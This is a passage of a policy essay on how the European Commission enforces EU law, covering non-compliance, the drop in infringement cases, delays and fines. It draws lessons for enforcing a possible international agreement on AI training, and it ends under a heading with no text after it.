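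Wrong transposition is harder to find. Between 2012 and 2023 the Commission opened 839 cases over laws that governments had reported but that were incomplete or incorrect, equal to about 6 per cent of the deadlines that governments had met, according to the European Court of Auditors. Some errors are honest mistakes, because states have some freedom in how they word their laws, but others are deliberate. In 1990 Germany was the only state to vote against a directive giving citizens access to environmental information, which its regional and local authorities feared would overwhelm them with requests. Although it had the lawyers to comply, Germany resisted the directive for almost ten years, first by missing the deadline and then by transposing it incorrectly.

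Compliance depends on people whom the national government may not control. In 2016 several French regions and departments required workers on publicly funded building sites to speak French, which broke the EU rules on the free movement of workers. The national government had not ordered this, so the regions and departments broke the rules deliberately, but the state did not necessarily do so.

In Ireland, farmers and landowners fought a directive protecting natural habitats, and the government wrote it into national law late and incorrectly and applied it selectively. The directive on environmental information caused hardly any dispute there, and Ireland carried it out fairly smoothly. The same administration handled both directives, although protecting habitats is harder as well as more disputed.

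### Waste water and asylum seekers

A 1991 directive required towns to collect and treat their waste water, with deadlines from the end of 1998 to the end of 2005 that depended on a town's size and where it discharged the water. When the directive was adopted, two-thirds of Spain's treatment plants did not meet the standard. In 1995 the government drew up a plan for about €10.8 billion of public investment, five times what Spain had spent on waste water between 1985 and 1993. Ministers could not comply by decree alone, because the plants had to be designed, sited and paid for.

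Italy, one of the EU's largest economies, had the same task. Almost two decades after the deadlines for larger towns, eighty of its urban areas still lacked proper waste water treatment, and the state faced fines. Many local bodies are responsible for waste water, and Italian governments did not get them to act. A state in this position is unable to comply at first, but after twenty years of funding other things, its failure is at least partly a choice.

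In September 2015, EU governments voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece, where most of them had arrived. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary's share was about 1,300 people, a small number for a country of almost ten million, but it took none. It argued in court that the decision was unlawful, lost in 2017, and still refused. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had all broken EU law by not taking part.

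A government that has fallen behind on waste water treatment usually admits that the rule is valid and asks for time. Most other governments in breach argue over what a rule requires. Börzel points out that Hungary and Poland instead denied that the EU had the right to impose the rules they were breaking. Extra money or officials would not have changed their position, and fines have had little effect on Hungary's later asylum policy.

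However, the subject of a law does not show whether a state that broke it was unwilling or unable to comply. Greece and Italy also broke asylum rules, but those rules made them responsible for most of the people who landed on their shores. Greece had a far heavier task than Hungary and a weak administration to carry it out.

Other parties can therefore learn more from a government's actions than from its explanations. A state that is trying to build treatment plants has a budget, contracts and building sites. Similarly, a government that says it cannot yet test its frontier AI models should be able to point to the testers it has hired and the money it has set aside. If it has turned down free help, lack of capacity is no longer a plausible excuse.

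### How much each view explains

The management school accounts for a good deal. Administrative quality explains why the United Kingdom complied better than Italy and Denmark better than Greece, and central offices helped poor new member states comply. Counting breaches by reasoned opinions also puts this school at a disadvantage, because it leaves out most infringement cases, which end earlier and probably include most of the honest mistakes. But poor administration does not explain why Germany resisted two environmental directives for years, or why Hungary would not accept 1,300 people.

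Enforcement theorists can point out that states break costly rules more often. States do worst on the environment and on justice and home affairs, relative to the number of directives in each field, and much better on competition and agriculture. Börzel's explanation is that rules that correct markets, such as pollution limits, are costly because they force firms and officials to change what they do. A cap on AI training would be a rule of this kind. Court action also seems to work on reluctant governments. Mbaye (2010) found, in data covering nearly forty years, that judicial proceedings can overcome a lack of political will. Of Börzel's 13,367 cases, the Commission referred 4,044 to the Court, and it had to bring fewer than a hundred of them back because the state had ignored the first judgment.

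Realists are right that power matters, since larger states resist for longer. But power does not explain why the United Kingdom complied so well or why Belgium, Greece and Portugal complied so badly. Even powerful states usually give way in the end, though they do so inside a union that brings them large benefits. In *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of Börzel's book, Finke draws a similar distinction between the rules of the common market, where the EU has a limited problem, and sensitive areas such as the resettlement of migrants, where the problem is more severe. An AI agreement would fall among the sensitive areas. Its two main parties, the United States and China, would resemble Germany more than Greece, because both have plenty of capacity and the power to resist.

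Parties, regions and lobbies can stop a government from complying with EU law, but anticipating their opposition can also lead it to negotiate a rule it can keep. There is less evidence that national courts act as enforcers. Börzel reports a study by Hübner of 1,310 national court decisions, which found that judges mostly refer questions to the EU Court of Justice because EU law is unclear, not to draw attention to a state's breach.

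Nearly all of this evidence comes from cases that the Commission chose to pursue. The number it opens has fallen so far since 2004 that Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, no longer consider it a reliable measure of compliance. Researchers also depend on the Commission for the records. In 2000 Börzel told officials that the individual cases in their annual reports did not add up to the published totals. The officials offered her their own database on condition that she did not use the figures she had compiled by hand.

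Researchers could get better data from inspections that do not depend on complaints or on the Commission's priorities. They could test the water leaving treatment plants in a random sample of towns in every member state, and record what each town had spent and whom it employed. They could do the same for labour inspections or asylum interviews. The EU could then randomly assign some of the failing authorities to receive money and expertise, and others a firm deadline with a fine. The results would show how many had been unable to comply and how many had been unwilling.

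## Does an enforcer that needs governments' support still enforce?

The European Commission opens far fewer infringement cases than it did in 2004. Kelemen and Pavone conclude that it deliberately stopped pursuing many breaches because it needed the support of the governments committing them. The Commission both proposes and enforces EU laws, and its proposals pass only if enough governments vote for them.

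The Commission sent 95 letters of formal notice in 1978, 1,952 in 2004 and 643 in 2018. The number fell by 67 per cent between 2004 and 2018, although the EU grew from 25 states to 28. Referrals to the Court of Justice rose from 15 in 1978 to 259 in 2004, then fell by 87 per cent to a low of 34 in 2016. No member state faced a growing number of cases. Cases increased in only three of 30 policy fields, and only because the Commission had reorganised its departments.

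### Forbearance at home and in Brussels

Kelemen and Pavone adapt political scientist Alisha Holland's theory about politicians who choose not to enforce a law but could enforce it later. A mayor might tell the police to leave unlicensed street traders alone because the traders vote. The favour wins votes only if the traders notice it, so the mayor makes it public and reserves it for groups whose support matters.

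The Commission has to please governments instead of voters. There are fewer than thirty, so it can reassure each one out of sight of the citizens and campaigners who want the law enforced. It also has reason to be lenient with all of them. Heads of government take about 80 per cent of decisions at EU summits by consensus, so sparing only a few friendly governments would anger others whose support the Commission needs. Most of the national legal experts Börzel surveyed saw no systematic bias in the Commission's choice of cases, but it could treat governments equally and still let many breaches go.

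### How the Commission's leaders took control of cases

The evidence for this motive comes from 24 interviews in 2020 and 2021, 17 of them with Commission insiders and the rest with others, such as members of the European Parliament, judges and campaigners. More than half a dozen officials told the same story about José Manuel Barroso, a former Portuguese prime minister who became Commission president in November 2004. At his first summits, other leaders berated him about infringement cases he had never heard of. Lawyers and departmental officials ran the cases with little political supervision, and some were so keen to prosecute that colleagues called them "ayatollahs". Barroso began taking a pilot's case full of infringement briefings to the summits.

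Barroso could not easily ignore the complaints. The whole Commission had resigned in 1999 over allegations of corruption, and French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005. He and Catherine Day, the Commission's top civil servant from November 2005, gave the president's administrative department much more say over cases. The Commission began deciding on cases every month instead of twice a year, so that governments no longer received many at once just before the holidays, and it paused decisions in the month before a summit.

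EU Pilot, the informal dialogue that began in 2008, also changed who decided whether to pursue a suspected breach. Previously, a Commission department needed the Legal Service's approval to drop one. Under EU Pilot, a commissioner had to approve each dialogue before it opened, and officials could close it without consulting the Legal Service. Complainants could not follow the dialogue, so they had little chance to put pressure on the government. In its published success rate, the Commission also counted a dialogue as a failure if it led to a formal case.

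One interviewee described officials who spent six months on a case and then heard that it was a bad time to bother Germany or France because a new law was under negotiation. After a few such experiences, officials stopped preparing cases they expected their leaders to drop.

Governments liked the new system, and their leaders largely stopped complaining to Barroso. Jean-Claude Juncker, who succeeded him in November 2014, found that EU Pilot delayed him when he wanted to act against a government, and the Commission stopped using it by default. Ambassadors lobbied to keep it, even the one from the Netherlands, which usually calls for stricter enforcement. A senior official recalled the Dutch ambassador explaining that Prime Minister Mark Rutte did not like to read in the newspapers that he had broken EU law. The number of cases the Commission opened at its own discretion recovered only partly.

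These interviews are good evidence that Barroso wanted less friction with governments, because officials who defended his reforms said so too. They are weaker evidence of how many sound cases the Commission dropped. Interviewees were often recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and several of the harshest accounts come from one former member of the Legal Service, which lost influence through the reforms. Kelemen and Pavone also don't show that the Commission got more laws passed in return, and the EU's legislative output has declined slowly since the late 1980s.

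### Other explanations for the fall

Börzel and Sedelmeier explain the drop in cases more optimistically, arguing that the EU passes fewer laws and states have become better at obeying them. But the number of new laws fell gradually, while the number of cases dropped suddenly after 2004, just as ten countries joined the EU, leaving more states that could break each law. Complaints to the Commission reached record levels, and national courts sent more questions to the Court of Justice. People may complain more because they know their rights better, so these signs are not conclusive. States do now transpose directives on time more often, which probably explains part of the drop, but cases unrelated to missed deadlines also fell sharply. It is harder to believe that breaches of every kind fell by two-thirds while complaints rose.

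Cheruvu and Fjelstul argue that EU Pilot settled honest misunderstandings before they became formal cases. Between 2012 and 2023, about 5,350 dialogues ended with the Commission satisfied, or roughly 450 a year. Even if all of them would otherwise have become formal cases, they would account for only about a third of the fall from 1,952 cases opened in 2004 to 643 in 2018. Kelemen and Pavone also date the start of the fall to 2004, four years before EU Pilot began. Private lawsuits in national courts did not simply replace Commission cases either, because the two had grown together for decades.

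Prete and Smulders (2021), in *The Age of Maturity of Infringement Proceedings*, see the Commission's greater selectiveness as a sign of maturity. The Court assigns its most significant cases to larger panels of judges, so if the Commission now brought fewer but more important cases, larger panels should be hearing them. Kelemen and Pavone found no such change. The Commission's win rate is also still about 90 per cent, as it was before 2004, although a rate that high could hardly rise much. Panel size is a crude test too, because a legally simple case about polluted water can affect millions of people. The European Court of Auditors also found that being selective helped the Commission check national laws faster.

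The Commission may also have legal reasons to let a breach go. In *The Strategic Nature of Compliance*, König and Mäder (2014) model a government deciding how faithfully to implement a directive and a Commission deciding whether to respond, each anticipating the other. The Commission is less likely to act if it expects to fail. Fjelstul and Carrubba found that it drops cases it thinks it will lose, although it still corrects many deliberate breaches. This gives governments a reason to make their breaches hard to prove. But the Commission presumably had the same reason to avoid weak cases before 2004, so legal caution cannot by itself explain the sudden fall.

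Enforcing a badly written rule can also do harm. According to Zhang's *An impartial guardian or a political entrepreneur?*, the Commission is sometimes lenient to protect the EU's legal order from its own loopholes, sometimes to get its laws passed, and sometimes for both reasons. It may also hold back because a government is in a domestic crisis. A closed file alone seldom shows which of these motives explains the decision.

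Some lawyers dispute that the Commission has relaxed its supervision. *The Watchdog is Still Watching* (Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli, 2022) describes constant letters, meetings and informal inspections through which the Commission presses Italy to comply. Many of these take place outside EU Pilot and appear in no statistics. The paper also reports that the Commission opened 13 per cent more cases in 2020 than the year before, some of them over small violations. Condinanzi coordinates the Italian office that deals with infringement cases, so he sees contacts that outsiders cannot, but he also works for a government that the Commission often pursues. Nobody has counted these informal contacts for the years before 2004, so it is impossible to say whether they replaced formal cases or had always accompanied them.

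### A €36 fine at the Austrian border

When the Commission is accused of being too lenient, it is usually unclear whether it had a good case. *Treaties Without a Guardian* (Scheppele, 2023) criticises the Commission's record on the rule of law, but the Commission's defenders can say that the law on judicial independence was unclear until 2018. *Separating the 'motor' and 'guardian' functions within the European Commission* (Skrbic, 2025) describes a clearer example of leniency.

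Austria belongs to the Schengen area, whose members have abolished routine checks at the borders between them. It reintroduced checks in 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving, and the EU authorised them until 10 November 2017. After that, the rules allowed checks for at most six months per threat, but Austria kept renewing them. In 2019 a legal scholar refused to show his passport on entering from Slovenia, was fined €36 and appealed. The Austrian court asked for guidance from the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2022 that a state cannot extend checks beyond six months on the basis of the same threat.

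The Commission agreed at the hearing that the checks had been unlawful since November 2017. The rules required it to issue a formal opinion if it had such concerns, and it admitted that it had not done so. It had not opened an infringement case either. Skrbic suggests that the Commission needed governments' votes to reform the border rules, and sympathises with its fear that a lawsuit over migration would strengthen Eurosceptic parties. He also warns against reading too much into one judgment, but the case does show that a written duty to act does not guarantee action if nobody can enforce the duty.

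### More cases in 2026

The number of new cases hardly changed from 2023 to 2025 and then rose sharply.

| Period | Cases opened | Cases closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 528 | 1,030 |
| 2024 | 567 | 535 |
| 2025 | 552 | 554 |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | 874 | 499 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026), and those for 2025 come from Bonini's *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases* (2026). The last row is from The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026), which summarises the Commission's latest annual report. The Commission opened 373 cases in the first seven months of 2025, according to its *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025). Together, these figures imply that it opened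 about 695 in the same months of 2026.

Part of the increase is automatic. In January 2026 the Commission took action on ten directives whose deadlines had just passed, according to EUbusiness' *EU January 2026 infringements package* (2026). Of around 1,500 open cases, more than 900 concerned incomplete or incorrect transposition, according to a draft by the European Commission (2025). The total therefore depends heavily on how many directives fall due, and is a poor guide to whether the Commission will confront a government over a difficult breach.

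Referrals to the Court are a better guide, because the Commission has to choose to litigate. It decided on 82 referrals in 2023 and 71 in 2025, about twice the 2016 low but less than a third of the 2004 figure. In April 2026 the European Parliament criticised the Commission for being reluctant to go to Court even over clear and persistent breaches, and for keeping its criteria for choosing cases secret. Parliament also complained that the Commission had published no monitoring report for 2024, the first gap since 1983. The Commission has since moved to a new kind of annual report, which covers its efforts to simplify EU law as well as enforcement. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), it also promised faster procedures and "more automaticity", which would leave its leaders less room to hold cases back.

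### When one state sues another

If the Commission will not act, another member state can bring the case itself under Article 259 TFEU. It must first take its complaint to the Commission, which hears both sides and has three months to issue a reasoned opinion. The state can then go to Court even if the Commission disagrees or never replies, and it does not have to show that the breach harmed it.

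The Court has decided only a handful of cases brought by one member state against another. Íñiguez (2022) explains in *The Enemy Within?* that the Commission tends to take over the strong ones, which then reach the Court as ordinary infringement cases. Many of the rest are political quarrels. Hungary, for example, sued Slovakia for refusing to let the Hungarian president in to unveil a statue, and lost in 2012. Tallberg pointed out that fear of retaliation also keeps governments from suing each other.

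Austria's case against Germany over a road toll shows what the article can achieve. Germany planned to charge all drivers to use its motorways and to compensate German car owners with a tax cut. The Commission opened a case but dropped it in 2017, after Germany changed the plan. Austria sued and won in 2019. The Commission's decision was not obviously wrong, since the Court's Advocate General had advised the judges to reject Austria's claim. But without Austria's lawsuit, the unlawful toll might have gone ahead.

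Even strong pressure at home may not be enough to make a government sue. In December 2020 the Dutch House of Representatives voted for its government to take Poland to court over the independence of Polish judges, but the government did not bring the case.

### What would settle the dispute

Independent lawyers could examine a random sample of closed files from before 2004, from the EU Pilot years and from after 2017. Without knowing which period a file came from, they would judge whether the breach had ended when the Commission closed the file. If most breaches had ended in all three periods, Cheruvu and Fjelstul would be largely right that early settlement replaced litigation. If the Commission had increasingly closed files while breaches continued, forbearance would be the better explanation. The Commission keeps these files confidential, but the auditors have already seen some of them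 and could run the study.

Researchers could run another test with public records. When a national court refers a question to the Court, the Commission usually submits its opinion, as it did over the Austrian border checks. Researchers could list the references in which the Commission argued that a national rule broke EU law, and check whether it had ever opened a case over that rule. If the share without a case rose after 2004, a fall in breaches could not be the reason, because the Commission had argued that every rule on the list broke EU law. Researchers would still need to leave out minor breaches and rules that the government had already changed.

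### Who should investigate breaches of an AI agreement?

Kelemen and Pavone's account suggests that an AI agreement should not make one office responsible for both investigating breaches and negotiating new limits. An office that wanted the United States to sign a stricter cap would have a strong reason to overlook an American laboratory's undeclared training run. The temptation could be stronger than it is for the European Commission, because the office would also depend on governments for access to data centres. It would gain most by being lenient to the United States and China, because they have the strongest AI companies.

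Condinanzi and colleagues object that an independent enforcer for the EU would require a treaty change, which many governments would be unlikely to accept. An AI agreement would have no existing treaty to amend, but governments might be just as reluctant to create an inspector they could not influence.

Separating investigation from bargaining also has drawbacks. An investigator with no power to bargain might have to pursue a harmless breach of a badly drafted rule, or be unable to overlook a late report in exchange for getting inspectors into a site. Governments could deal with this by letting investigators decide only whether a breach had occurred, and giving a council of the parties the power to excuse it. The council would have to vote openly, give reasons and set a date when the excuse expired, so any leniency would be public.

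Investigators also need secure jobs and funding. EU governments nominate the commissioners, and their leaders propose the Commission's president, who may hope for a second term. Officials recalled that Barroso feared infringement cases would prevent his reappointment. The head of an AI inspectorate could serve one long, non-renewable term. The inspectorate's budget could come from contributions fixed for several years, so a government under investigation could not cut its payments without openly breaking the agreement.

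If the inspectorate still failed to act, other parties would need another way to enforce the agreement, like the right in Article 259 to bring a case themselves after three months. Smaller states could bring a case jointly, which would make it harder for a powerful government to retaliate against any one of them. But the accused government would have to accept the judges' authority in advance, and the states bringing the case would need the inspectors' evidence, because they could not inspect an American or Chinese data centre themselves.

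## How long does enforcement take?

A penalty deters less the later it arrives. In the enforcement model described earlier, a country that gained 9 a year by being the only one to cheat complied only if the others responded within about 2.7 years. For its 2024 report, the European Court of Auditors measured how quickly the Commission responds. It analysed the records of all 9,051 cases from 2012 to 2023, questioned 15 Commission departments and followed 31 cases in detail.

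The closed cases that ended at the first letter, about three-quarters of the total, took 1.2 years on average. Cases that ended after a reasoned opinion took 2.3 years, and those that ended after a first judgment took 4.7. The Commission resolved 96.6 per cent of cases before it proposed a fine. These averages leave out the 1,398 cases still open at the end of 2023, which probably include many of the slowest.

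### Targets and actual times

The Commission sets itself targets that are not legally binding. It aims to close a case or refer it to the Court within a year of the first letter if the state missed a transposition deadline, and within three years for other breaches. If a state loses in Court and still does not comply, the Commission aims to close the case or refer it again within 18 months of the judgment.

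These generous targets allow six and a half years for the Commission's own steps: two years to check a national law, three years for the formal procedure and 18 months after the judgment. The time the judges need for the first case is extra.

The table shows the average times the auditors found, by the year in which the Commission closed or referred the case.

| Year | Missed deadlines: first letter to referral or closure | Other breaches: first letter to referral or closure | First judgment to second referral or closure |
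|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 10.7 months |
| 2017 | 1.0 years | 2.4 years | 22.8 months |
| 2020 | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 25.4 months |
| 2022 | 1.3 years | 2.9 years | 28.1 months |
| 2023 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 42.8 months |

In 2023, 72 per cent of the missed-deadline cases took longer than their one-year target, and 48 per cent of the other cases took longer than their three-year target. After a first judgment, 71 per cent of cases took longer than 18 months.

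The Commission's central administrative department had urged the other departments to clear old files, and the clean-up in 2023 inflated that year's figures here too, especially the 42.8 months. But the 2022 figure was already ten months over target. The early figures are too low because the auditors counted only cases opened since 2008, so no case they counted as closed in 2012 could have been open for more than five years.

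The 31 detailed cases span the whole period from the complaint, the discovery of the problem or the missed deadline to closure. The auditors give a length for 27 of them, with a median of 4.2 years. Hungary settled one in about two months, while one against Italy took 10.7 years. The auditors picked these cases to cover every stage of the procedure, so a typical case may well be shorter.

### Where the time goes

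States have fixed periods to answer the two letters, about four months in total, but the Commission takes much longer to decide what to do next. In missed-deadline cases, it took 9.8 months on average to move on from the first letter. Some of this waiting makes sense, because the case becomes unnecessary if the state's parliament soon passes the missing law.

The delay in a case against Austria is harder to understand. The Austrian government answered the first letter four times without offering to correct the problem, and the Commission still took 1.8 years to send a reasoned opinion. In another case, Italy and the Commission went through five rounds of letters between 2015 and 2019, and the Commission never sent a reasoned opinion. The transport department told the auditors that the case was complex and that the complainant had raised two separate issues.

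Delays also build up before the first letter. For 12 of the complaints the auditors studied, the Commission took a median of about 700 days to open a formal case. It did so within a year only once, over the Cypriot limousines. Informal dialogue adds to the delay. The Commission missed its one-year target for handling complaints in 84 per cent of those that went through EU Pilot, compared with 30 per cent of the rest.

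Going to court then adds more time. Belgium had until January 2016 to transpose a directive on high-speed internet networks. The Commission decided to sue in July 2017, the Court ruled in July 2019, and Belgium complied 106 days later. Romania missed a June 2017 deadline for a directive on money laundering. The Commission decided to sue in July 2018, and the Court ruled in July 2020, a year after Romania had passed the law. Both cases used the faster route under Article 260(3), but the fines still came more than three years after the missed deadlines.

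Enforcement can take far longer when the Commission has to return to Court to seek a fine. In April 2004 the Court ruled that Italy had failed to recover unlawful subsidies from employers, but it did not fine Italy for ignoring that ruling until 2011. The Commission cannot return to Court immediately after a first judgment, because the judges require it to give the state enough time to comply.

### The Commission's reply and the cases since 2023

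The European Commission accepted nine of the auditors' ten recommendations, including one to look for bottlenecks and another to review whether its proposed fines deter governments. It refused to publish each year how well it meets its targets. It said it had designed the targets for internal use and that reporting on them could lead staff to put speed before thoroughness. It added that the facts and the law can change during a case, and that its arguments have to stand up in Court.

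That is a fair defence of long cases in general, since a rushed case that fails in Court may leave the breach in place. But it does not explain the 1.8 years in the Austrian case. Without published figures, outsiders also cannot tell careful work from a file nobody has touched.

Cases have since become slightly shorter, averaging 34.3 months in the first seven months of 2025, down from 36.4 months in 2024, according to the European Commission. The average fell even though nearly a fifth of the cases the Commission closed in those seven months were more than five years old.

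The backlog is growing, however. The Commission had 1,559 open cases at the end of July 2025, according to the European Parliament, and close to 2,000 a year later, according to The Brussels Times. At that year's pace, it would need about four years to clear them. The wait for new cases may be shorter than this suggests, because many of them concern missed deadlines. Parliament has asked the Commission to set a time limit for the informal dialogue too.

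### Set against the pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

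The table shows how many doublings would fit into each EU duration if that pace continued. It also uses two longer doubling times that METR (2026) estimated in January: 130.8 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 196.5 days (6.5 months) for the whole series.

| EU duration | Doublings at 3.6 months | At 4.3 months | At 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline, first letter to referral or closure (1.6 years) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
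| Other breaches, first letter to referral or closure (3.3 years) | 11.0 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| First judgment to second referral or closure (42.8 months) | 11.9 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| All the Commission's targets added up (6.5 years) | 21.7 | 18.2 | 12.1 |

At the fastest rate, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 1,100 hours in 1.6 years, roughly half a year of full-time work. In 3.3 years it would reach 28 years of full-time work. Extrapolating to six and a half years gives about 45,000 years, which has no practical meaning.

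The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

But some doublings of the time horizon represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff,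 who judged none of them useful.

Time horizons also do not measure how dangerous a model is or how much a country would gain by building it in secret. And if states limited training, the trend should slow, at least among those that complied. The comparison is therefore most useful as a rough guide to how far a violator could pull ahead while the other states were still exchanging letters. Even at the slowest rate, its models' time horizon would grow about 70-fold in the 3.3 years that an ordinary EU case takes to reach the Court or close, and by then the developer would have long since replaced the model in dispute.

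### Interim measures and expedited judgments

The Court can act much faster than this. Article 279 TFEU lets it order interim measures, which bind a state until the final judgment. The Commission has to show that its case looks sound, that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighs the order's burden on the state. In an emergency, the Court's president or vice-president can issue a provisional order before hearing the state's side. The president can also put a case on the expedited procedure, which moves it ahead of others and cuts down the written arguments.

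In 2016 Poland almost tripled the logging it allowed in part of the Białowieża Forest, one of the last primeval forests in Europe. The Commission sent its first letter that June. Thirteen months later, on 20 July 2017, it sued and asked the Court to halt the logging. Within a week the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop logging except where public safety required it. By September the Commission was complaining that logging had continued, and in November the Court warned Poland that it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day if it disobeyed. The final judgment came in April 2018, nine months after the Commission sued.

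Enforcement moved faster in 2018, when Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges, which forced out about a third of them. The Commission sent its first letter on 2 July and gave Poland one month to answer instead of two. It sued on 2 October, and on 19 October the Court of Justice's vice-president ordered Poland to let the judges return. The order came 109 days after the first letter, almost exactly one doubling at METR's latest rate. Poland changed the law within weeks, and the final judgment followed in June 2019.

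Even a quick judgment can come too late. In 2012 the Court took only five months to rule against Hungary for suddenly lowering the retirement age of its judges. By then Hungary had replaced many of the judges it had forced out, and many never returned to their posts. An interim order might have kept the posts open, but the Commission had not asked for one.

An illegal training run would be a strong case for an interim order, because a laboratory can restart a paused run, but nobody can be sure of recovering a finished model once people have copied it. However, the Court can order interim measures only in a case already before it, so the Commission must first learn of the breach and send the two letters that precede a case. A government can also ignore the order. Poland did so in 2021, and the Court responded with daily fines.

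### Is the Commission slow or reluctant?

The Polish judges' case shows that the rules allow the Commission to act quickly when it wants to. The 2023 clean-up also suggests this. The Commission closed almost twice as many cases that year, when its central department pressed for decisions, as it did the year after, so many of those files were evidently not waiting for new facts. But the Commission had little to investigate in the Polish case, because the law was public and its effects were plain, and it does not have the staff to give hundreds of cases the same attention.

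The Commission's case files could largely settle whether staffing or political will does more to slow enforcement. For each case, auditors could separate the days spent waiting for the government, the days spent on legal analysis and translation, and the days a finished draft spent waiting for approval from the Commission's leaders. If analysis took most of the time, more lawyers would speed up enforcement. If drafts waited months for approval, and waited longer when the Commission needed the government's vote, a lack of political will would be the bigger constraint. The auditors could not do this fully in 2024, partly because the case management system did not show when the Commission had actually created some of its cases.

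An experiment would give a clearer answer. The Commission could randomly assign some departments extra staff and others a firm date by which every case must go to the Court or close with published reasons. If extra staff made little difference but the firm date did, the Commission could have acted sooner with the staff it had. Researchers would also have to check whether the breaches had ended, because the easiest way to meet a deadline is to drop the case.

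## Do fines and withheld funds move a government that refuses?

Most EU governments give in before the Court of Justice fines them. The few that held out are the best evidence on whether losing money can make a government comply after it has decided to refuse.

### How the Commission calculates a fine

The Commission multiplies four numbers to get the daily penalty payment it proposes:

- a flat rate, which the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) puts at €3,560
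- the seriousness of the breach, from 1 to 20
- its duration, at 0.1 for every month, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3
- the state's ability to pay, from 0.03 for Malta to 6.49 for Germany

The last number now depends only on the size of a state's economy. The Commission used to count population as well, but dropped it in 2025 after a Court ruling in a case against Poland.

Suppose Hungary has ignored a judgment for 24 months when the Commission decides to go back to Court, and the Commission rates the breach 10 out of 20 for seriousness. Hungary's factor is 0.31, so the Commission would propose

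3,560 × 10 × 2.4 × 0.31 = €26,486 a day

For the same breach, Germany would face €554,506 a day.

The lump sum uses a lower flat rate of €1,190 and the number of days since the first judgment. If the second judgment comes three years after the first, Hungary's lump sum is

1,190 × 10 × 0.31 × 1,095 = about €4.04 million

The Commission would propose this amount because it exceeds Hungary's minimum of €1.03 million. Even with the highest scores for seriousness and duration, the formula gives Hungary a penalty payment of only €66,216 a day, or about €24 million a year.

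In 2020 the EU Court of Justice ordered Romania to pay €3 million, although the Commission's method gave about €4.5 million. In 2024 it fined Hungary far more than that method could produce.

### What 47 fines achieved

Between the Maastricht Treaty and the end of 2023, the Court of Justice fined states in 47 cases, according to the European Court of Auditors. The state complied in 31 of them, on average 1.3 years after the fine, and the breach continued in the other 16.

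| | State complied | Breach continued at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 31 | 16 |
| Of which environmental | 11 | 10 |
| Fines | €258.9 million | €1,406.8 million |
| Largest payers | France (€88.5 million), Spain (€80.0 million) | Italy (€1,018.9 million), Greece (€284.9 million) |

The 1.3-year average makes fines seem to work faster than they do, because it leaves out the 16 unresolved cases. In 13 of these the state had been paying for more than three years, and in six for more than eight. Italy could easily afford its fines. The billion euros it has paid since 2011 averages less than €100 million a year, and the state spends over €1 trillion a year.

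However, a country can make a lot of progress while its case stays open. In 2014 the Court fined Italy €40 million over illegal landfill sites, plus €42.8 million every six months, with the six-monthly fine falling for each site that Italy cleaned up. If Italy had done nothing, it would have owed about €810 million by the end of 2023. It had paid €261.8 million by then, which suggests that it had dealt with most of the sites, unless many payments were late. A fine that falls with each partial fix gives a government a reason to act even when it cannot soon fix the whole problem.

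The record also does not show what states would have done without a fine. Some of the 31 may have been about to comply anyway. The record leaves out the daily fines that the Court imposed on Poland in 2021, which were for ignoring interim orders rather than a final judgment.

### Who gains from the breach

Falkner (2018), in *A causal loop?*, read all 32 judgments the Court had given by the end of 2016 on states accused of ignoring an earlier ruling. In 22, she found that the breach saved the government money or helped it win votes, and that the government had no other convincing reason for it. In five, regional or other bodies had blocked compliance, and in three the law clashed with an important national policy. Only two looked like honest disagreements about what the law required, and the Court did not impose a fine in either.

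Falkner had to infer these motives, since governments don't admit in court that they are breaking the law to win votes. A government that delays building a treatment plant saves money even if the delay happened only because it failed to get its regions to act, so her count of 22 is probably an upper limit on deliberate breaches.

She concludes that dialogue would not have ended most of these breaches and that few would have ended soon without fines. But she also warns that a fine can become an "infringement tax", which a government pays so that it can continue the breach, and that even Greece could afford this. Falkner (2016) studied three cases in detail and found that the Commission kept using softer methods alongside fines, such as co-financing and bad publicity, because penalties alone did not always work.

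The political scientist Andreas Hofmann, whose 2018 study the auditors cite, attributes the longest cases to interest groups. A government gives way early if the group that profits from the breach is weak, and holds out if the group's support matters to it. If he is right, most cases that remain when the Court considers a fine involve strong lobbies. Fines would then look weaker than they are, because the threat of a fine may already have settled the easier cases.

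Falkner would raise the fines and speed up the procedure. Governments think in election cycles, and a fine that arrives ten years after the breach often falls on a government that had no part in it. In *Deterring the State versus the Firm*, Bogojević and Petit compare environmental law with competition law and find that the EU uses gentler deterrents against states than against companies.

### Four open refusals

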